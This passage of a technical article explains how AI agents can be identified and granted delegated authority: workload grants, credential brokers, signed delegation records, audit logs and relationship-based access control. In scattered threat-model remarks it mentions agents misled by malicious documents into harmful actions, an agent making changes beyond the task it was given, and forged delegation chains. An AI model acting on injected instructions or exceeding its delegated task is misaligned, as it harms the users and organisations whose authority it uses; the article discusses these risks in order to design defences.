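  "sub": "wimse://example-co.agents.platform.example/agent/7f3d9a2e",
  "aud": "https://auth.code.example.com",
  "iat": 1796480520,
  "exp": 1796480820,
  "jti": "7d0f5a2b",
  "name": "Coding agent",
  "groups": ["billing-team"],
  "roles": ["developer"]
}
```

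The first line identifies the issuer, and "sub" holds the agent's permanent identifier, which the platform must never give to another agent. The "aud" line names the authorization server that should accept the grant, and the grant expires after 300 seconds. The last three lines are properties the platform asserts about the agent. The service decides what those properties allow the agent to do, for example by letting agents in the billing team write to the billing repository.

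Each customer of the platform must have a separate issuer. Otherwise, a service configured to accept agents from Alice's company might also accept another customer's agents.

This convenience creates risks because the authorization server must accept an agent it has never seen before, as long as the grant comes from an approved issuer. If any employee can create an agent and put it in the billing team, any employee can get that team's access. The company therefore has to control who may assign these properties on the platform. The platform could also impersonate any of the company's agents.

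The first version of the draft, from August 2026, leaves other problems unsolved. The grant is a bearer token, and Carleton lists proof of possession as unfinished work. The draft also covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so with WAG alone, the repository's log would identify the coding agent but not Alice. Carleton intends WAG to work alongside separate delegation mechanisms that would supply her name.

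That version describes itself as "early, exploratory", and most of its sections are placeholders. The draft has since reached version 02. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that engineers from Anthropic, Defakto, Okta, OpenAI and Ping Identity submitted it. It is still an individual draft that no working group has adopted.

Companies have begun to use the Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) despite its early stage. Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), published on 8 December, announced beta support in two products and called WAG "an open standard", which overstates its current status. The beta is public for Claude Tag, where administrators choose which Slack channels can reach a system, and private for Claude Managed Agents, which hosts agents for other companies. The monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog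 accept the grants in their MCP servers. CVS Health, a US healthcare company, uses them to connect its agents to internal MCP servers.

A company can also put its own identity provider, the system that manages its logins, between the agents and the services. Each service then needs to accept only that provider instead of every agent platform the company uses. Defakto's identity provider supports WAG now, and Okta is building support. Anthropic gives no figures on how many agents use the grants or how well the arrangement has worked, so the announcement is evidence of early adoption but not of improved security.

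### Services that accept only API keys

Federation doesn't work with a service that accepts only an API key. Something still has to store the key, but it can be a credential broker instead of the agent. The broker is a separate service that makes the call for the agent and returns the response.

The design has some support in the WIMSE discussions. Bu (2026), in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, argues for separating the part of an agent that plans from the part that uses credentials. A malicious document might take over the planning, but the part that uses credentials would still have its own, narrower rules to enforce.

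Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, sets out a detailed version. Suppose the company keeps its invoices in an old accounting service that accepts only API keys:

1. Alice deposits her key for the accounting service with the broker and sets limits on what agents may do with it.
2. The coding agent creates a temporary pair of keys and uses them to identify itself to the broker.
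3. The broker issues a delegation token tied to the agent's key. The token lists the permitted operations and resources, and refers to Alice's API key without containing it.
4. To read an invoice, the coding agent sends its request to the broker with the delegation token and a DPoP proof.
5. The broker checks both, calls the accounting service with Alice's key and returns only the answer.

```
coding agent      --> broker                --> accounting service
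(delegation token     (checks the token,        (checks only
 and its own key)      adds Alice's API key)     the API key)
```

The broker is stricter than a vault that adds the key to any request for the right service. If the delegation token allows the agent only to read invoices, the broker will refuse a request to delete one, even though Alice's key would permit it. But if the token's limits are broad, the broker is little better than the vault at stopping a misled agent.

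Sweeney lets agents create their own keys because SPIFFE needs an administrator to set up identities in advance, and a short-lived agent may run outside any trust domain. But from the key alone, the broker can tell only that the caller holds the same key as before, not what program the caller is or where it runs. Sweeney intends the scheme to be compatible with WIMSE identifiers, so a company could add attestation where its platform supports it.

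The broker also becomes a valuable target because it holds working credentials for many people and services. The theft of Drift's tokens shows the danger of storing many credentials together, although Drift was not a broker of this kind. The broker also handles every response, so an intruder could read the data as well as steal the credentials. If the broker fails, every agent that depends on it stops.

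The accounting service receives only Alice's API key, so only the broker's log shows that the coding agent was involved. An investigator would have to match that log to the accounting service's records, and could not identify the agent if the log were missing or altered.

Sweeney's proposal is a first version with a single author. It is dated July 2026 and expires on 29 January 2027. Sweeney names several related drafts. The closest describes a broker that gives agents short-lived substitute credentials. Another takes the opposite approach and would let agents hold their own refresh tokens, so they can work while the user is offline.

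### Agents on laptops

Attestation works best when the platform is separate from the people and programs it checks. A cloud provider can confirm which server a container runs on, and the container can't easily interfere with that check. If Alice runs the coding agent on her own laptop, that separation often doesn't exist.

Suppose SPIRE runs on the laptop and issues the coding agent's identity to any program running under Alice's account. Her text editor could get that identity, and so could a malicious package she installed by accident. The company could issue the identity only to a program file with a particular digital fingerprint, but many agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python. The fingerprint would then identify Python, which can also run any other script.

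A security chip in the laptop can help prove which machine sent a request and, in some setups, that the machine started with approved software. The chip doesn't show which of Alice's programs sent the request. Malware running under her account may also be able to steal the agent's key from memory or change the agent's instructions.

The sandbox that NIST recommends for local agents would help here because it separates the coding agent from Alice's other programs, and software outside the sandbox could check what is inside. The company could also run the agent on its own servers and let Alice control it from her laptop. Otherwise, she can log in and approve a key the agent has created, but then the proof of the agent's identity depends on her approval and the security of her laptop.

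### Software, instance or sub-agent

So far "the coding agent" has sounded like one thing, but the name could refer to a piece of software, to one team's setup of that software, or to a single run. Alice's planner and Bob's planner may be identical copies of the same program, for example. An identifier can be more or less specific:

| What the identifier names | What a log could show | Main difficulty |
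|---|---|---|
| Software | "planner, version 4" | Alice's and Bob's planners look the same |
| A configured agent | "Alice's planner" | Two runs at the same time look the same |
| A running instance | "Alice's planner, started at 10:40" | A delegation to this instance is useless after a restart |
| A sub-agent | "reader started by Alice's planner" | The platform may not see a separate program |

OAuth gives each application a client identifier, but people have not always been precise about whether it refers to the software or to one running copy. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that this question came up at the IETF's 127th meeting, in a joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth groups. But WIMSE's charter is explicit that it covers identity at runtime and excludes the identity of static software, according to API Evangelist's *WIMSE*.

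Even runtime identities are often fairly coarse. In SPIRE, several copies of a program that meet the same conditions normally share a SPIFFE ID. The subject in GitHub's token identifies the repository and branch, so two builds from the same branch have the same subject. The subject in Trigger.dev's token identifies the organization, project and environment, so two tasks in one project can have the same subject. WAG's identifier belongs to a configured agent, which may last for weeks or months.

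A configured agent seems the most practical delegate to name in a delegation record. Alice can delegate to "my planner" whichever server it runs on, and the delegation survives a restart. Each run can still have its own key and be identified separately in the log, so an investigator can tell two simultaneous runs apart.

A permanent identifier reduces privacy, though. Flanagan worries that services could compare identifiers and piece together what one person's agents have been doing, such as looking for a new job or managing an illness. A service can sometimes check that an agent has authority without learning whose agent it is. The privacy risk matters less inside Alice's company, where the point is to trace a change back to her, than in an online shop.

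A sub-agent's identity is harder to prove. If the planner starts the reader agent in a separate container, the platform can attest the reader and give it its own identity. But many sub-agents are only a new conversation with the model inside the same program. The planner and the reader then share one operating-system process, so SPIRE would issue the same identity to both. The planner could create a key for the reader and sign a statement that the key belongs to the reader. But the planner could also use that key itself, so the repository could not verify that a request came from the reader.

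## What a delegation record must contain

A certificate can prove to the document server that its caller is the reader agent, but not that anyone asked that agent to open Alice's design document. The delegation record has to show that someone did, both when the request arrives and months later if something has gone wrong.

Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, say that after an agent acts, an organization should be able to trace the chain of delegations from the agent back to the principal whose authority it used. The organization should also be able to find out what authority the agent claimed, under what conditions, and at what point the decision to act occurred. Otherwise it may know that an agent changed a file but not whether the delegations allowed the change. The report, a Decentralized Identity Foundation document, is at a very early stage (its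 abstract is still a placeholder) and doesn't define a format for the records.

Nobody has agreed on a standard format yet, but the proposals have a lot in common. This record of Alice's delegation to her planner combines fields from several of them, with invented names and values:

```
{
  "id": "del-1041",
  "delegator": "user:alice",
  "delegate": {
    "agent": "spiffe://example.com/billing-team/alice-planner",
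    "software": "planner 4.2"
  },
  "root_principal": "user:alice",
  "parent": null,
  "grants": [
    { "action": "read",  "resource": "docs/billing/invoice-design" },
    { "action": "read",  "resource": "repos/billing" },
    { "action": "write", "resource": "repos/billing" }
  ],
  "task": "Fix bug 512: wrong totals on invoices",
  "conditions": [
    { "action": "write", "branch": "main", "requires": "approval by user:alice" }
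  ],
  "starts":  "2026-12-03T10:38:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-03T18:00:00Z",
  "further_delegations": 1,
  "approval": { "method": "login with security key", "evidence": "consent-733" },
  "status": "https://delegations.example.com/status/del-1041",
  "signatures": { "delegator": "k3Vt9...", "issuer": "p8Zc2..." }
}
```

The issuer is the company's delegation service, a program that checks new delegations and stores the records.

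### Who delegated to whom

Each delegation needs its own ID because Alice may delegate to her planner ten times in a week. The ID lets her withdraw today's delegation and leave yesterday's in place, and it lets a log show which one the planner was using. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, computes the ID as a hash of the record's contents, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters them. The ID therefore also helps to detect tampering.

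The delegator field identifies the party giving the authority. The delegation service needs it to check that this party had the authority to give, since otherwise anyone who could create a record could grant access to the repository. Alice might also move to another team before the record expires, so Nelson's format has an optional hash of the delegator's roles and groups at the time of delegation. If these have changed, the service can block the request, but by default it allows it and signals that the agent needs fresh authorization.

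The delegate field must match the identity the agent proves when it makes a request. A record without a delegate would work like a bearer token, because any agent could use it. Alice's record names her planner as a configured agent. It also lists the software version, which would help an investigator if version 4.2 turned out to be faulty.

Nelson goes further and lets a record include a fingerprint of the model, its version, its system prompt (its standing instructions) and its settings. If the fingerprint no longer matches, the check fails. This would stop the company that runs an agent from quietly swapping in a different model, but a routine model update would also stop the agent until the user authorized it again. That may not matter for a job that lasts an afternoon, but it could frequently interrupt an agent that runs all year.

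The root principal is Alice, who is also the delegator here. The two fields differ further down the chain. When the planner delegates to the reader agent, the record might be:

```
{
  "id": "del-1042",
  "delegator": "spiffe://example.com/billing-team/alice-planner",
  "delegate": {
    "agent": "spiffe://example.com/shared/reader",
    "software": "reader 2.0",
    "instance": "run-2207"
  },
  "root_principal": "user:alice",
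  "parent": "del-1041",
  "grants": [
    { "action": "read", "resource": "docs/billing/invoice-design" }
  ],
  "task": "Summarize the rounding rules in the invoice design",
  "conditions": [ { "action": "read", "max_requests": 5 } ],
  "starts":  "2026-12-03T10:41:00Z",
  "expires": "2026-12-03T10:56:00Z",
  "further_delegations": 0,
  "approval": { "method": "covered by parent", "evidence": "consent-733" },
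  "status": "https://delegations.example.com/status/del-1042",
  "signatures": { "delegator": "w5Hn1...", "issuer": "b7Qx4..." }
}
```

The delegator is now the planner, a program that cannot be held responsible for the result, so an investigator must be able to trace this record back to Alice. Following the parent field is enough. The record repeats her name only for convenience, and the delegation service must make sure the name matches the chain.

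The parent field also lets the service check attenuation. The service compares del-1042 with del-1041 and finds that the reader gets one of the planner's three permissions, for less time, with no right to delegate further. Without the parent field, the service could not make this comparison, and the planner could grant the reader access to the payroll.

The link must point to one particular delegation. Sweeney describes a weakness in OAuth's token exchange standard that was disclosed in February 2026. It lets a compromised go-between combine tokens from two unrelated delegations, which produces a properly signed token for a chain of delegations that never happened.

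The record del-1042 names a single run of the reader agent because Bob's planner uses the same agent. If the record named only "reader", it would also cover requests the reader made for Bob's planner, which is the confused deputy problem again. To prevent this, the reader must identify the delegation it is using in every request. Running Bob's job as a separate instance that cannot use Alice's record is safer still.

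### What the agent may do, and why

Each grant pairs an action with a resource. "Read" alone could cover everything the service holds. Nelson requires a list of permitted actions, and anything not on the list is denied. A record can also list forbidden actions, which take precedence over permitted ones. It can also set "boundaries", which the company running the agent cannot override. Nelson bans ordinary language from the list of actions because a service can't reliably enforce a phrase like "the usual billing files".

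*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is less strict and allows a record to contain an OAuth scope, a machine-readable policy, both or neither. If the record has neither, the limits come from the access token that carries it. In the paper's example, the policy lets an agent check the stock of one particular item and do nothing else.

The task field records what the permissions are for. Suppose the coding agent fixes the bug and also rewrites the tax table in the same repository. Both changes are within its permissions, so the repository would accept them, but a reviewer could see from the task field that Alice had asked only for the fix. Bucci and Lu make the general point that a credential usually leaves out the purposes and limits behind a grant, so a system can stay within its technical authorization and still depart from what the principal intended.

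Liu and colleagues include an optional plain-language summary of the delegated work. Nelson instead requires a hash of the instructions given to the agent by its operator, the company running it. If the operator later changes the instructions, they will no longer match the hash. Finding out what changed requires the original text, so Nelson also requires that text to be kept, either in the record or in separate storage, where an auditor can check it against the hash. The hash does not show whether the agent followed the instructions.

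Conditions cover cases where simply allowing or denying an action is too crude. Alice lets the coding agent write to the repository but wants to approve each write to the main branch. Without a condition, she would have to allow all writes or none.

A condition is only useful if some enforcement point can check it. The repository can detect the main branch, but not whether an agent is being careful. One of Nelson's optional fields is harder to check. It lists the sources whose instructions the agent may follow, such as the user or the system prompt. In principle this would block a payment prompted by a stranger's email, but the software would have to work out which text led to the payment, and that may be difficult after the model has read the email and the user's request together.

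### When authority ends and how far it can spread

A record with no expiry would have one of the main faults of a static key. The start time matters less, but it prevents an agent from using the record to justify something it did before Alice agreed.

Clocks can be wrong or changed, so Nelson takes the official time from the log that stores the record instead of the user's computer. Liu and colleagues require the time of each delegation to fall while the delegator's own token was valid. They also recommend that the server reject a new delegation if its time differs from the server's clock by more than five minutes. Their record has no expiry field, so the access token's expiry has to limit how long the delegation lasts.

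The number in "further_delegations" sets whether the delegate may delegate at all and how long the chain may become. Alice's planner may extend the chain by one level, to the reader and the coding agent, which may not delegate further. Without a limit, the chain could keep growing. Attenuation would still stop the authority from widening, but more programs would hold it, and a malicious document could mislead any of them.

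Setting the number to zero does not prevent the reader from passing on what it has read or making requests at another agent's suggestion. In both cases, only the reader would be visible to the document server.

### Approval, revocation and signatures

Alice's delegation record describes the authority she gave and refers to a consent record, consent-733, which preserves how she gave it. The consent record would contain the permissions and wording shown on her screen, how she logged in, and when she agreed. If she later denies approving the write access, the delegation record alone might show only that somebody used her account.

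Sweeney's draft includes consent records because a person may approve a job long before an agent carries it out. Agents may also need approval when nobody is at a browser. The draft adapts an OpenID Connect method that sends the request to the person separately, for example on a phone. It also provides for asking again when circumstances change. Liu and colleagues suggest that a server might ask the user before approving a delegation if the agent is new, the operation is risky, or the work moves to another organization's systems.

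A consent record is evidence that Alice pressed "approve", but not that she read the list, so it is most useful when the list is short enough to read.

The signed record can't contain the delegation's revocation status, because that may change after signing. Instead, it contains an address where a service can look up the current status. Without this lookup, the document server might accept a delegation that Alice had already withdrawn. Nelson lets the user mark an important delegation so that a service must refuse the request when it cannot check for revocation.

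The signatures make changes to the rest of the record detectable. If the planner added a payroll permission, the signature would no longer match the contents.

### Fields for access and fields for review

The document server needs only part of the record to decide whether the reader may open a document. The rest is mainly for people who investigate later.

| Field | Use when a request arrives | Use in a later review |
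|---|---|---|
| ID and parent | Find the chain and check attenuation | Trace an action back to Alice |
| Delegator and delegate | Compare with the identities the agents have proved | Show who was involved |
| Actions, resources, conditions, times, further delegations | Decide whether to allow the request | Show what the agent was allowed to do |
| Revocation status and signatures | Reject withdrawn or altered delegations | Show that the record is genuine and when it stopped being valid |
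| Root principal | Apply rules that depend on the person, such as blocking former employees | Find who is responsible |
| Software version | Usually none | Look for a faulty version |
| Task and evidence of approval | Usually none | Compare the result with what Alice wanted |

Using the task to decide access would be risky, because the planner wrote the reader's task and a misled planner could describe anything as part of fixing the bug.

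Even a complete delegation record shows only what an agent was allowed to do. To find out what happened, an investigator also needs the service's log, with the ID of the delegation in each entry:

```
10:42  user=alice  actor=coding-agent  delegation=del-1043  write  invoice.py
```

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes four kinds of record that share a tracking number. Interaction records hold what the user asked for and approved, and action records hold what the agent did. Delegation records are much like Alice's. Authorization transition records hold each change in permissions, including revocations, so an auditor can work out which permissions were in force at any moment.

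In one example, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket they can't cancel. The user's agent had contacted a booking agency's agent, which had contacted an airline's agent. From the final booking alone, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or who should pay the refund.

### Three proposed formats

The proposals closest to Alice's record are all individual IETF drafts with no standing as standards. The draft by Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, expires on 8 December 2026, and Nelson's expires on 15 December. Nelson also offers open-source software and a hosted service that implement the protocol. Sweeney splits the information among a delegation token, a signed receipt for each delegation and a consent record.

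| | Liu and colleagues | Nelson | Sweeney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegator | Required | Required, as the user's public key | The user, through the original consent |
| Delegate | Required | No required field | The agent's temporary key |
| Software version | No field | Optional fingerprint of the model and its setup | Optional checksum |
| Actions and resources | Optional, since the access token may hold them | Required | Operation and resource, with optional limits |
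| Time | Time of delegation | Start and end | Short-lived token, with optional time limits on each permission |
| Earlier delegation | Position in an ordered list | Parent's ID, if there is one | Signed receipt for each delegation |
| Evidence of approval | Reference to the original consent, in some setups | User's signature | Consent record |
| Who signs | Authorization server, preferably also the delegator | User, for the original delegation | Delegation server |

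The drafts differ largely because they are designed to prevent cheating by different parties. Nelson is concerned that the operator might tell the agent to do something the user never agreed to. The required fields therefore tie the user's permission to the operator's instructions but don't name the agent. This makes sense for a person who uses another company's shopping agent, but it matters less to Alice, whose employer runs the agents and owns the repository.

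Liu and colleagues want a record of every delegation between agents that neither an agent nor the authorization server can forge alone. Their format would suit the planner's delegation to the reader. The draft is less clear about Alice's own delegation, because it defines a delegator as an agent but elsewhere treats the user's grant to the first agent as the first delegation. The draft also covers only simple chains, so its format cannot describe a coding agent that combines authority from Alice's and Bob's planners for one job. Alice's record has the same limit because it has a single parent field.

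Sweeney puts more trust in the server, which approves and signs every delegation and can therefore revoke one quickly. According to the draft, its receipts and Nelson's "answer different trust questions and can coexist". A company could use both, but it would have to keep two sets of records consistent.

### Keeping the records trustworthy

If the planner could write directly to the store of records, it could forge a record of Alice delegating the payroll to it. Liu and colleagues describe a process in which an agent can only propose a delegation. The authorization server checks the agent's own token, confirms that the proposal doesn't exceed what the token allows, asks the user if necessary, and then signs the record. Alice's company could likewise let only its delegation service write to the store.

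The company then depends heavily on that service, because an intruder who took it over could sign any delegation. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that the delegator also sign each record with its own key. An intruder on the server could not produce the planner's signature, and the planner's owner could not easily deny a delegation the planner had signed.

This protection works only if services require both signatures. The draft requires the server's signature but only recommends the delegator's, so an intruder could leave out the planner's signature, and a service that accepts records without it would treat the record as valid.

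A valid signature also doesn't prove good intentions. A planner misled by a malicious document can sign a harmful delegation with its genuine key. A user can be misled too. In Nelson's process, the operator shows the user the proposed permissions before the user signs them. A dishonest operator might show one list and send another to be signed, unless the user has software from someone else that displays the list being signed.

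Signatures do not show whether someone has deleted a record, so several proposals use an append-only log, which accepts new entries but makes it detectable if anyone changes or removes an old one. Slides from the IETF (2026) describe how a system uses SCITT, a design for such logs, by submitting a signed statement and getting back a receipt or an address where it can collect one later. Nelson requires the user's delegation to be in such a log before the agent starts, so nobody can create it afterwards to excuse what the agent did.

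Kühlewind and Birkholz distinguish attestation, which helps show which program produced a record and in what state, from the log, which shows that the record existed at a certain time. A false record can still be attested and logged. They therefore want the agent, the service it calls and the user's software each to keep records, so that an auditor can compare them, and they want someone independent of the agent to run the store that holds the records. They acknowledge that this won't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

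Bucci and Lu add that a record's value as evidence also depends on ordinary administration, such as who can see it and how long the company keeps it. For Alice's bug fix, a database that only the delegation service can write to, with a copy run by a different team, would probably be enough. A log run by an outside party makes more sense when the companies involved might have a dispute.

### The AUDIT proposal at the IETF

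*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May 2026 request to the IETF for a "Birds of a Feather" session on common audit records for agents. In these sessions, IETF participants discuss whether to take up a new subject. Kühlewind and the other proponents, Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT and Pam Dingle of Microsoft, wanted to form a working group to define the records and a way to pass tracking information between services.

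The need is greatest where several organizations are involved. Reece (2026) argues in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing methods assume a single trust domain and few delegations, so they don't adequately describe or verify authority that agents pass on repeatedly between companies. Sweeney (2026) responded to the AUDIT proposal by asking for guidance on chains in which one step uses an API key or a browser cookie. Such a step carries no information about the delegation, which leaves a gap in the trail.

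The IETF declined Kühlewind's request on 6 July 2026 without giving a reason, according to the request's public history. In November, it held an AUDIT session on the subject at its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. According to the IETF agenda, the session covered uses by consumers and by companies that set up cloud systems, followed by half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter of a possible group. The rules excluded presentations of particular solutions, so the session was not a place to choose a record format.

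The agenda ended with questions for the participants and next steps. It doesn't include their answers, and it is unclear whether the IETF will form a working group. The architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz is still an individual draft, and its field names are placeholders. The current version, 01, dates from September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. A company that wants delegation records now has to choose or invent a format and may have to convert its records later.

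### What the records reveal about people

Flanagan, who wrote about the San Francisco meetings on 1 December, worries that this kind of traceability will expose the people behind the agents. Ordinary web tracking might show that somebody visited several airline sites, while a delegation record could show that they wanted a cheap flight that accommodated a medical condition and let them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. The task, conditions and approval that make a record useful to an investigator also reveal what the person wanted and what limits they had.

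Delegation records also make it easier for services that share a customer, such as an airline, a hotel and a clinic, to compare identifiers. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge this problem. Even if the records contain no text about the task, a shared tracking number shows that the requests belong together, the list of delegates shows who took part, and the parent links show how they divided the work.

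The simplest answer is to send only the fields that determine access. The airline needs to know that the agent has permission to book a flight below a certain price, but not the reason for the trip. The task and the consent record can stay in the store where the delegation began, because the service wouldn't use them to make its decision.

Selective disclosure makes it possible to do this with a signed record. One common method works as follows:

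1. The issuer adds a random value to each field and computes a hash of the two together.
2. It signs the list of hashes instead of the fields themselves.
3. The agent shows the airline only the fields it needs, with their random values.
4. The airline computes the hashes of those fields and checks that they appear in the signed list.

The airline can verify the price limit without seeing the medical condition. Sweeney lists a separate draft that extends SD-JWT, a credential format that allows this selective disclosure, so that one holder can delegate a credential to another.

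This hides the contents, but if the agent shows the same signed list to the airline and the hotel, they can still match the signatures. To prevent this linking, the issuer would have to produce a fresh copy for each service. A service could also refuse to deal with agents that don't disclose everything.

Pairwise identifiers address the linking more directly. The airline might know the customer as "a91" and the hotel might know them as "x37", and only the issuer could connect the two. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest this for services that don't need to compare records. But every other identifier has to differ too, including the record's ID, its parent's ID and the agent's public key. A passenger's name or a delivery address would still identify the person.

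They also suggest replacing the whole chain with a meaningless reference, such as "chain-7f", when a request leaves an organization. An outside service would then see only that reference, and Alice's employer would keep the list that connects it to Alice, her planner and the coding agent. The outside service couldn't check the chain and would have to ask the employer after an incident. That seems reasonable between companies with a contract, but less so between strangers.

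Append-only logs make privacy harder because they are designed to prevent deletion. Nelson's protocol publishes each signed delegation to the log, including the permitted actions and the user's public key. If a person used the same key each time, anyone able to read the full entries could track that person's delegations. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow the log to hold only a hash of sensitive content, with the content itself kept in a store that allows deletion. The entry would still show that something happened at a certain time. If the content was short and predictable, a reader could also guess it and check the guess against the hash, unless the hash included a random value.

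These methods can hide much of a person's information from the airline and the hotel. None of them hides the person's identity from whoever keeps the full records, because an investigator must be able to connect the identifiers after something goes wrong. Alice's employer keeps the full records of her work, and it can already see most of what she does in its repositories. For somebody booking a trip to a job interview, the record keeper would probably be the company that provides the agent, and its records would cover the airline, the hotel and the clinic together.

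## Computing permissions from recorded relationships

Alice's delegation record shows what she let her planner do, but she can only delegate access that she has herself. If she leaves the billing team at noon, the record will still look valid until 18:00. The document server must also check whether Alice may open the design document now before it lets the reader agent open it.

Relationship-based access control stores the relationships between people, groups, agents and resources in one place. The system computes each permission from these relationships when a request arrives, so changing one relationship changes every permission that depends on it.

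### Tuples, rules and checks

The store holds each relationship as a tuple, a short statement with three parts:

```
(folder:billing-docs,      viewer,  group:billing#member)
(group:billing,            member,  user:alice)
(document:invoice-design,  parent,  folder:billing-docs)
```

The first tuple makes every member of the billing group a viewer of a folder. The second puts Alice in the group, and the third puts the design document in the folder. No tuple connects Alice to the document directly, so her right to read it has to come from a rule. In the language of OpenFGA, an open-source system for this kind of access control, the rule might be:

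```
type document
  relations
    define parent: [folder]
    define viewer: [user] or viewer from parent
```

The last line means that a document's viewers are the people a tuple names as viewers, plus its folder's viewers. OpenFGA's *Concepts* distinguishes direct relationships, which have their own tuple, from implied ones, which follow from the rules.

A check is a yes-or-no query, such as whether Alice is a viewer of the design document. The tuples form an authorization graph, and the system searches it for a path:

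1. It looks for a tuple that makes Alice a viewer of the document and finds none.
2. It follows the document's "parent" tuple to the billing folder.
3. It finds that members of the billing group are viewers of that folder.
4. It finds Alice in the group, so the answer is yes.

If Alice leaves the team, an administrator deletes the second tuple. The search then fails for every document in the folder, unless Alice has access by another path.

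OpenFGA follows the design of Zanzibar, the permission system for Google Drive, Calendar, YouTube and many other Google services. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019) report in *Zanzibar* that the system held more than two trillion tuples and answered more than 10 million queries a second. It searches branches in parallel and stops when one settles the answer. Searches through deeply nested groups can still be slow, so Zanzibar keeps a precomputed index for some of them. However, one changed tuple can require tens of thousands of updates to the index.

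### How Zanzibar avoids outdated relationships

Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in more than 30 places, so most checks can use a nearby copy. A copy may be a few seconds behind. If Alice removes Bob from a document's viewers and then adds a customer list to it, a server that hasn't yet received the removal would let Bob read the list. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

Using the latest data for every check would prevent this, but it would require slow communication between distant data centres. Zanzibar instead uses a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp:

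1. Alice removes Bob, and the database gives the change a timestamp.
2. When Alice saves the customer list, the document service checks her permission against the latest data. Zanzibar returns a zookie with a later timestamp than the removal.
3. The document service stores the zookie with the new version of the document.
4. When Bob tries to open the document, the service sends the zookie along with its check. Zanzibar must then use data at least as recent as the zookie, which includes the removal.

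The method depends on Google's Spanner database, which gives a later timestamp to any change that could have resulted from an earlier one, even if the two happened in different data centres.

A document's zookie protects new content, but it doesn't make every withdrawal take effect immediately. If Alice withdraws the reader's delegation and nobody edits the document afterwards, the document's zookie is older than the withdrawal, so a check could briefly use outdated data and let the reader in. Passing on the zookie from the withdrawal would prevent this. Outdated data is less of a problem when an agent tries to change a document, because Zanzibar checks changes to content against the latest data.

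According to OpenFGA's *Query Consistency Modes*, OpenFGA does not cache answers by default, so every check reads the database. Turning caching on makes checks faster, but they may miss a recent change. A service can still skip the cache by requesting "higher consistency".

The documentation recommends skipping the cache only for recently changed resources, but as of September 2026 the sample code does the reverse, using the cache for a document that has just changed and the database for one that hasn't. A developer who copied the code would risk outdated answers in the cases it is meant to handle.

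OpenFGA has no equivalent of zookies yet, although its developers are considering one. SpiceDB, a similar system from AuthZed, has an equivalent called ZedTokens.

### Adding agents to the graph

The easiest way to add an agent is to treat it like an employee. In OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals*, a bot that sorts bug reports becomes a member of a project and can then read everything in it. This is sensible for a bot with a permanent job, but the graph doesn't link the bot to the person who set it up, so the bot keeps its access if that person leaves. OpenFGA recommends that permissions be "delegated, not copied" for agents that work on someone's behalf.

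Two researchers published a detailed model of delegated permissions in June 2026. It is an overlay, meaning that it adds agents to a company's existing permission rules and leaves people's access as it was. An agent may open a document only if three conditions hold:

- a person has permission to open it
- a chain of valid delegations runs from that person to the agent
- the agent has an active session in the document's scope

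A session is one live run of an agent. In this model, a scope is an area of the company's resources, such as a project or department, and does not cover actions. A session in a department's scope also covers the projects inside that department.

As a formula, the set of people and agents who may view a document is:

```
allowed(view, doc) = people(view, doc) ∪ ( in_scope(doc) ∩ delegates(view, doc) )
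```

Here people(view, doc) is everyone who could already view the document under the company's own rules. in_scope(doc) contains the agents with an active session in the document's scope, and delegates(view, doc) contains the agents that a chain of delegations connects to one of those people. The symbol ∪ combines two sets, and ∩ keeps only the members they share, so an agent must be in both in_scope(doc) and delegates(view, doc) to view the document.

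### A check on the reader agent

At 10:42, Alice's planner has asked the reader agent to summarize the design document. The graph contains the three earlier tuples and these five:

```
(user:alice,           delegatee,  agent:alice-planner)   until 18:00
(agent:alice-planner,  delegatee,  agent:reader)          until 10:56
(session:s1,           actor,      agent:reader)
(scope:billing,        holder,     session:s1)
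(folder:billing-docs,  in_scope,   scope:billing)
```

The document server checks whether the reader may view the document:

1. Alice may view the document, through her group and the folder.
2. Her delegation leads to the planner, and the planner's leads to the reader. Neither has expired, so the reader is one of her delegates.
3. The document's folder is in the billing scope, where session s1 is active. Its actor is the reader, so the reader is in scope.
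4. The reader is in both sets, and the server returns the document.

The same check would refuse the planner, which is Alice's delegate but has no session in these tuples.

At 10:57, the planner's delegation to the reader has expired without anyone having to delete anything. The search from Alice now stops at the planner, so the server refuses the reader even though the reader's session is still open.

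Suppose instead that Alice leaves the billing group at 10:50. Both delegations are still valid, but they no longer start from someone who may view the document, so the reader loses access too. The administrator who removes Alice from the group doesn't need to know that she has any agents. With a static key, somebody would have to remember to cancel it.

### Six types of delegation

The researchers distinguish six types of delegation and explain how each would fit into the graph:

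| Type | Example | How the model expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The planner may do anything Alice may do | A plain delegation tuple |
| Scoped | The planner may use only some resources or actions | Sessions limit the resources, but the basic tuple has no limit on actions |
| Conditional | The planner may act only on data from the EU | A condition on the tuple |
| Depth-bounded | The planner may delegate once and the reader may not | A separate relation for each permitted step |
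| Temporal | The delegation ends at 18:00 | An expiry condition on the tuple |
| Group | Two of three managers must agree | A separate check before anyone writes the tuple |

The researchers publish the full rules for the temporal type but only outline how to add depth limits and group approval. They compare full delegation to classical impersonation because it has no limits, although the agent still appears in the graph under its own name.

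### The soundness theorem

The researchers prove that the three conditions hold whenever the rules let an agent in. For an agent a, an action r and a resource o:

```
If a ∈ allowed(r, o), then there is a person u such that
    (i)   u has permission for r on o under the company's own rules,
    (ii)  a chain of currently valid delegations runs from u to a, and
    (iii) a has an active session in a scope that covers o.
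```

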